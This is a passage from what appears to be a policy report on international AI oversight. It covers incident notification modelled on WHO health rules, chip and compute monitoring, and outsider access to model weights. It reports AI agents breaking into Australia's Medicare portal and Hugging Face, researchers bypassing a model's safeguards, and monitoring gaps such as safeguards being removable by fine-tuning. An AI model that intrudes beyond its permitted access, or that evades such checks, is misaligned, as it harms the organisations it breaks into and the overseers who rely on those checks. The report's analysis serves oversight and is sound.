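According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The same worry appears in a text on AI-enabled cyber incidents from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by mistake, a prompt message from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but only if American officials believed it.

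Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel, and staffing has caused trouble before. The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That arrangement did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed it.

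The governments have not said what should follow an alert either, and a line is of little use if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link. At the September summit, the governments also promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, which may help if it covers how to respond.

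### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, the governments had not announced a date for the next session of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials held one around the leaders' meeting. Neither government appears to have published a threshold, staffing plan or procedure for the incident channel by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on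 minimum guardrails for AI safety, though the phrase is vague. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The United States seems able to accept a channel with its main rival because no third party is involved. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to global rules while in Shenzhen. China also wants the bilateral dialogue, but its foreign ministry sees the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

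### How states report outbreaks of disease

The 2005 International Health Regulations, under which governments report to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, are the best-developed precedent for notifying an international body. They bind almost every country and settle most of what the American and Chinese governments left open.

1. A few diseases always count. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza requires notice.
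2. For other events, national officials use a decision instrument with four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?
3. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report.
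4. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state owes it an initial reply within 24 hours.
5. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk justifies it.

The state first decides whether an event must be reported, but the WHO's head can declare an international emergency without the state's consent. The recommendations that follow are not binding, and the WHO has no right to send investigators into a country that does not want them.

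States have often failed to report disease outbreaks. In September 2019 the WHO publicly complained that Tanzania had not shared clinical data on suspected Ebola cases. Some governments, including Ethiopia's and Sudan's, have reported "acute watery diarrhoea" where outside experts suspected cholera, so what gets reported depends heavily on who names the event. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases from a statement on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked for information the next day and received details from Chinese officials on 3 January, well past the 24-hour limit for a reply.

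In the COVID-19 case, the right to use outside reports let the WHO start asking questions without waiting for China to notify it. But the WHO could not make China answer promptly or allow WHO staff to investigate in Wuhan.

The United States, the state that matters most for AI, is also withdrawing its support for the regulations. It rejected amendments to them in July 2025, citing its sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026. A similar body for AI would face the same objection from the start.

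### The Medicare breach under the health rules

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a good test of the decision instrument. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

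The table adapts the WHO's four questions to AI.

| Health question | Version for AI | Answer for the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the impact serious? | Did the system cause serious harm? | Probably no, because the data were aggregated statistics |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The same | Yes, it was the first of its kind in Australia |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could it harm systems in other countries? | Yes, an American company's agent had entered an Australian server |
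| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might other states restrict the model or its maker? | Probably no, because the model was internal |

Two answers are yes, so the United States would have had to give notice. The answer on harm was also less certain at first than it looks now. Acting prime minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems.

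A rule that requires notice after two yes answers may cover too many AI incidents. Any agent with an internet connection can reach a foreign server, so the answer to the question about spread will nearly always be yes. Many incidents are also unusual for now. Governments would probably want to require notice only when an incident causes serious harm or has a serious chance of causing it.

The rule would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. If the company had told the US government on 12 August, and officials had taken the full 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to pass it on, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach.

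Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Its staff found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which they began after the Hugging Face incident in July. A deadline for notifying another state cannot speed up that discovery. The health regulations address this problem by requiring states to maintain disease surveillance. The equivalent for AI would be a domestic rule requiring developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

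OpenAI also delayed reporting the breach after learning of it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. The health regulations discourage such delays by requiring states to send a first notice quickly and add details later.

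The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after it arrived. The International Health Regulations require every state to keep a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. A similar contact point for AI would have almost no sovereignty cost, and Australia could set one up without a treaty.

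### Why states keep quiet

Governments that report a problem early sometimes suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and their government promptly told the WHO. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting new variants.

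If a government reports an AI incident, other states could ban its companies' products. The report might also reveal what the country's most capable models can do and which safeguards failed, or give victims evidence for a lawsuit. If the incident involves a military model, the government may not want to admit that the model exists.

The choice can be put as a comparison. Let L be what a state loses when others learn of an incident, and B what it gains by reporting the incident itself. If the state hides the incident, others find out anyway with probability p, and the state then suffers an extra loss R for having hidden it. Reporting costs L − B and hiding costs p(L + R) on average, so reporting is cheaper when

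p > (L − B) / (L + R)

With invented values of 10 for L, 2 for B and 5 for R, the state should report if the chance of discovery is above 53%. If other governments agree to keep notices confidential and avoid hasty bans, L might fall to 6, which would lower the threshold to 36%.

The WHO's right to use outside reports raises p, which is probably why it matters more than the 24-hour limit. A similar right may work less well for AI incidents. Sick travellers turn up in foreign hospitals, but a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed by its victim. Services Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. An international body would depend more on security researchers, journalists and company employees willing to talk.

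Rivals benefit from reporting AI incidents to each other mainly because it helps prevent misunderstandings that could lead to retaliation. This gives the United States and China a reason to notify each other even though they compete in AI. The information they need to share can be quite limited. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could still hinder it.

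### The score

The table scores five designs. The three binding ones assume an exemption for national security.

| Design | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China channel as announced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OECD reporting framework | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Binding duty to notify one other state, with agreed triggers and a deadline | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
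| AI version of the health regulations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| The same, with a right to investigate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The US–China channel scores below even the UN's scientific panel because neither government has promised to send any particular message through it. If the two governments added a list of triggering events and a political promise to try to report them, the channel would score O1 P2 D0 A1, a total of 5. The health regulations score 9, one point more than the AI version, because they have no exemption for national security.

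This order holds under any positive weights, except that the OECD framework would overtake the binding duty between two states if delegation counted more than five times as much as obligation and precision.

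## Monitoring computing power

Compute monitoring would let an international body gather its own evidence about a state's AI chips, whereas other states learn of an AI incident only if someone reports it.

### Why chips

Chips are easier to monitor than the other things that go into a frontier model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space. Chips also carry serial numbers.

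Computing power is concentrated mainly in the United States and China, which have 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, according to the United Nations panel. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

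The number of chips limits what their owner can train. The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly

C = N × R × u × t

where N is the number of chips, R is the number of operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, R is about 10¹⁵, and u is often around 40%. A company with 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company with 100 would need almost eight years.

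### Six methods

The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive. The last column draws mainly on two reviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 techniques, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers those that could work within about a year.

| Method | What outsiders learn | What the state or company exposes | Readiness |
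| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared totals | How much compute a state says it has | A few numbers | Ready |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | The size and site of each data centre | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Its general location | About a year |
| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are and how much electricity they draw | The outside of the site, and electricity records | Ready for large sites |
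| Data-centre visits | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, equipment and anything else inspectors notice | Ready |
| Devices that report on the work | What the chips are doing | Models, data and code, unless something protects them | Mostly years away |

Declared totals of computing power require little new information, because cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. Their weakness is that the state or company reports on itself. The EU's AI Act relies on figures that developers supply, as did an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical way to check the figures under either.

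A register of individual chips allows spot checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspecting agency could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. The burden would probably be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. The operator of one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% a year.

Baker and colleagues consider declaring who owns chips much less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, because an ownership declaration contains no models or algorithms. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

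Location checks use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip answers with a secret key of its own, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is building a system of this kind, which will reportedly start with its Blackwell chips.

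Satellites can find a data centre without the host government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. This detection threshold rests on a single analysis. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, few enough for an inspectorate to examine one by one.

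Satellite monitoring has no sovereignty cost as defined here, because one state can photograph another's data centres without the other government agreeing to anything. Collecting electricity records does have a sovereignty cost, because utilities would have to hand them over. The records are also weak evidence of what the power is used for, since climate simulations and aluminium smelters draw heavy, steady power too.

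During a visit, inspectors compare the chips in the racks with the register, but they only need to check a random sample. If a fraction p of the entries is false, a sample of k entries will include at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 1% are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time. Fixed cameras, or a video tour in which the auditor tells an employee where to go, are cheaper but provide weaker evidence.

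Inspectors could also stay outside a data centre and measure power, heat and network traffic at its edge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the sites.

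Devices that monitor the chips' work might be features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, or sensors that measure power use. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors check the declaration against evidence from the devices, then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s can explain all but 10,000 chip-hours a day. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so it would take almost two years for the unexplained time to add up to one such run.

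Few of these devices are ready. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using measurements such as power and network use, but only where the operator cooperates. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on people, such as staff interviews and whistleblower protection, could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

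Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often take their place. For now, checking what a rival's chips are doing means asking the rival to admit more inspectors, so the sovereignty cost of this monitoring is higher today than it may be in ten years.

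### How nuclear safeguards work

The nearest working model is the way the IAEA checks nuclear material at sites that states have declared.

1. The state tells the agency which sites hold nuclear material and how much each one has.
2. The operator records every delivery and removal, and the state passes the accounts to the agency.
3. Inspectors visit, compare the accounts with what they find, and measure samples.
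4. They put seals on containers and leave cameras in tamper-evident housings. If nobody has broken a seal by the next visit, they don't need to measure that material again.
5. The agency works out how much material is missing from the accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Chips would fit this system well. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, removes 5,000 and ends with 114,700, then 300 are missing. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, because a plant that handles plutonium in solution always has some measurement error. But they are harder to follow between sites, because they give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up.

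### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on counting and sealing material. Plutonium in a sealed container can't become a bomb, and its owner can often leave it there for years. A chip, however, is useful only when it is running, and its owner can switch it from a translation service to a prohibited training run by changing the software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore describes computing power as much more "dual-use" than fissile material. Counting and sealing chips tells inspectors only where they are, and inspectors need much deeper access to find out what the chips are doing.

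Data centres also serve the military. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe would arise at commercial sites too. A state could exempt any data centre that serves its armed forces, but that might remove some of the largest sites from the register.

The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the United States and China, the states that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only from members without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered, and no inspector counts the material in their warheads. An AI agency that inspected all their large data centres would need a kind of access that the IAEA has never required of them.

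A threshold for chips would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI ability, and developers can improve a finished model without another large training run. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring probably can't stop a particular ability from spreading permanently, but they think it could let governments examine the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

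### Answering one question and hiding the rest

A government might accept closer monitoring if outsiders learned only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a data centre had carried out a training run above 10²⁵ operations. Privacy-preserving verification aims to limit disclosure in this way, and Cankaya and colleagues have proposed a design for it.

1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data.
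2. The international body receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the body picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure checking facility, where any alteration would produce a different hash.
4. The facility reruns the work to confirm that it gives the declared results, tests it against the rules, and reports only its conclusion.

The body needs to check only a sample of records. By the formula for sampling chips, 3,200 checks would give it a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand. A passive splitter in the optical fibre protects the operator by giving it a copy of everything the body receives, so it can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

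Another approach, confidential computing, uses security features in the chip. The chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", very little can leak. Baker and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

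Both approaches still depend on trust:

- Somebody has to monitor the building to confirm that all traffic passes through the device, so the technology reduces what inspectors see but does not remove them.
- Both sides must believe that the checking facility leaks nothing and reports honestly.
- The answer covers only the data centres that the state has declared or that others have found.
- Features inside a chip require trust in its maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The United States would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature from Huawei. Cankaya and colleagues put their device outside the chips partly to avoid this problem, and no single processor in it needs the trust of both sides.

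Better technology reduces only part of the sovereignty cost. It limits what outsiders learn, but the state is still committed to answering questions about its computing power and letting someone else judge the answers. Ansari notes that even the engineers who proposed fully automatic checks inside chips thought governments would see such checks as a violation of sovereignty.

### Monitoring other countries' chips

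States have been much more willing to monitor chips abroad than to let anyone monitor their own. The clearest example is American export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and BIS can check afterwards where the chips went. Some foreign data centres have a standing authorisation to receive the chips, and in return they must keep an inventory and report to BIS twice a year.

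The United States extended these controls on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. In effect, an American regulation now requires a data centre in Malaysia to know who its customers' parent companies are.

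Congress has considered going further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and by July it was due to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The bill's supporters reply that its text rules out any requirement that would hinder a chip's function (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *The Chip Security Act*).

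The United States gives up no sovereignty under this system. The buyers accept its conditions because they want the chips. In Krasner's terms, this is a contract as long as they could refuse without ending up worse off. Export controls cannot replace mutual monitoring, because they cover only chips that leave the United States. China learns nothing from them about the American data centres that hold most of the world's largest clusters.

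Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor an international agreement. This is technically convincing, since a location check works the same way whoever receives the result, but it is less certain politically. Governments that first encounter location checks as an American tool for withholding chips may not welcome them from an international agency, and Ansari finds that some countries already see proposals to govern compute as a way of preserving American dominance.

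No state has yet agreed to let an international body monitor its AI chips. In April 2026 Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. None of the agreements announced since then provides for a chip register or inspections. The United States and China agreed to a channel for incidents and a dialogue on testing, and the Paris declaration covers evaluation.

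### The score

The table scores five designs for a state that hosts large data centres. All five are binding but exempt national security, and none gives the international body a say in whether a training run may start.

| Design | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential yearly declaration of total compute | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
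| Chip register with location checks | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Register and visits to declared data centres | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Register, visits and privacy-preserving devices | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Register, visits and devices whose data inspectors can read | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

No choice of positive weights reverses this order. Adding privacy-preserving devices to visits does not raise the score, because inspectors are already entering the site, although a government would probably still prefer visits alone. The same devices without the privacy protection would raise it by two points.

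The scores understate the importance of the national security exemption. Removing it would raise obligation from 2 to 3, adding only one point to each total. But the register would then cover data centres that do military work, which could lead the United States and China to refuse one they might otherwise consider.

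## Giving outsiders access to models and weights

Outsiders can learn that a large training run took place by monitoring chips, but they have to examine the resulting model itself to find out whether it can break into a power company or help someone make a pathogen.

### Five grades of access

Developers can let outsiders in to five different depths.

1. Testers send ordinary queries over an internet connection and read the answers. They learn how well the model's safeguards hold, but a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done what they asked.
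2. Testers query a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. They learn what the model can really do, which is also what a rival government would most like to know.
3. Testers inspect the model's internal workings while it runs. They might look for signs that it recognises a test, or change its internal state and watch how the answers change. The weights stay on the company's servers.
4. Testers examine the weights on the owner's premises. They can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, but they leave without the files.
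5. Outsiders hold their own copy of the weights, and can run or alter the model wherever they like.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Because of Fable's additional safeguards, someone testing it alone would have met refusals on many tasks that Mythos could carry out.

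Outsiders who receive a copy of the weights can keep using the model without the owner's cooperation, which every other form of access requires. If relations sour, the company can end remote or on-site access, leaving testers with only their notes. Anyone holding a copy can also remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the British AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes.

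Each new holder is also another place from which the weights can leak. If n holders each have a probability p of losing a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak over t years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each holder of a model's weights independently has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 10% with one holder and 64% with ten. A leak does less harm once better models exist, but a government that asks for a copy will usually want the newest model, whose leak would do the most harm.

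### What governments have obtained

Most of the access that governments have today comes from companies, and much of it goes to the company's own government.

The American institute, CAISI, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

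President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who may get it before the public does. The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence.

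The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Brookings noted that the order does not directly mention testing and that its connection to CAISI's evaluations was unclear.

None of this has a sovereignty cost for the United States, because the American government is examining American companies' models. British testing comes closer to international oversight. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), was among the organisations that tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But it was the company that had invited the British testers. The US government had not promised them access, and it cut off all foreign access to the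 model within days of the launch.

| Arrangement | Who gives access | Who receives it | Legal force | Deepest access publicly described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | American developers | Their own government | Voluntary | Queries with safeguards removed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of covered models | The US government | Voluntary | Not specified |
| British tests | American developers | A foreign government | Voluntary | Queries to an unreleased model |
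| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | The European Commission | Binding | Weights, if the Commission asks for them |

### The EU's powers over model makers

The EU is the hard case because its member states have given a body above them, the Commission, a binding right to examine models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information and documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and require changes to a model or take it off the market (Article 93). Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

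Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it begins an evaluation. It must also either have found a company's answers insufficient or be investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Each request for access has to give reasons and a deadline.

Once those conditions hold, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state during a test. The Commission may ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and more. It may also make the company switch off logging so the company can't record what the testers did. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security, and a company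 can object to an expert who lacks independence. The regulation leaves the conditions of access to be set in each decision, so it doesn't settle whether the Commission would examine weights at the company's offices or take a copy.

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

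The Commission's tone then hardened after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman told reporters in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, that urged EU leaders to ensure the Act was fully enforced, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to Stanciuc. The Commission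 has announced no demand for access under Article 92.

The law may not apply as broadly as the Commission would like. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach in these cases. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI.

### Whether this is international delegation

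Bradley and Kelley define international delegation as a grant of authority by states to an international body to make decisions or take actions. The AI Act fits that definition. Twenty-seven governments have given the Commission powers that each could have kept for itself, and none of them can veto a particular demand for access.

How much control an EU member state gave up depends on whether it has a frontier developer. France has Mistral, so the French government has accepted that officials in Brussels may examine the weights of a leading French company. Most member states have no frontier developer, and gave up control over models that they don't host and could hardly have inspected alone. These states probably gained influence, since American companies are more likely to answer the EU than a small country like Slovenia acting alone.

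The United States has delegated nothing to the European Union. Its companies accept the Commission's powers as a condition of selling in Europe, much as foreign data centres accept American conditions to get chips. The sovereignty cost to the United States, as defined here, is therefore zero, although American officials may well dislike European testers reading an American company's weights. The AI Act is thus good evidence that states will create deep, binding access to models when most of the models are foreign, but weak evidence about what the United States or China would accept for their own models.

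A conflict with American law is also possible, and more plausible than it sounds. If the US government barred foreigners from accessing a model while the Commission was demanding its weights, the company would have to break one law or the other unless the two governments reached an agreement.

### The American hold on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Officials had failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The directive barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

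The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

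The episode suggests that the US government treats the best American models partly as national assets. If it had worried only about danger, it could have stopped everyone from using them, but it restricted access by nationality and restored it to Americans first. The restriction also applied to allies. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*).

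The export controls can be read in other ways. They may have been the quickest legal tool available. The government had also been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February, when it told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. And the controls lasted only 18 days, which hardly looks like a settled policy of keeping models at home. Still, a government willing to cut off customers in allied countries would presumably think hard before letting an international body examine the weights.

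Anthropic has since promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to support the tests with its own staff and computing power. It hopes this could become a template for global coordination, but so far the promise is only to the US government.

### How chemical inspectors enter without learning everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to solve a similar problem because inspectors needed to look for nerve agents in factories and military bases that also held unrelated secrets.

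Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council of the convention's inspection body can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may negotiate what they see there under rules known as managed access. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

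The table gives some of the measures that the convention allows, with a rough equivalent for each in AI.

| At a chemical site | For a model |
| --- | --- |
| Cover sensitive equipment and remove papers | Hide the training data, code and network design |
| Log off computer systems | Run the tests on machines cut off from the company's network |
| Analyse samples only for listed chemicals and their traces | Report only whether the model passed an agreed test |
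| Let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random | Let inspectors choose at random which versions of a model to test |
| Admit only individual inspectors to certain areas | Let one vetted tester work with the weights |

These measures would protect information about how a company built its model better than information about what the model can do. In a chemical plant, the secrets are mostly separate from what inspectors are looking for, so a test for nerve agent need not reveal the recipe for a new drug. With a frontier model, the ability that worries the inspectors may itself be the military secret. If a test shows that an American model can break into power stations, China would learn something valuable even from a report that said only "fail". Coe and Vaynman's security requirement applies here too, and careful procedure can't remove all of the risk.

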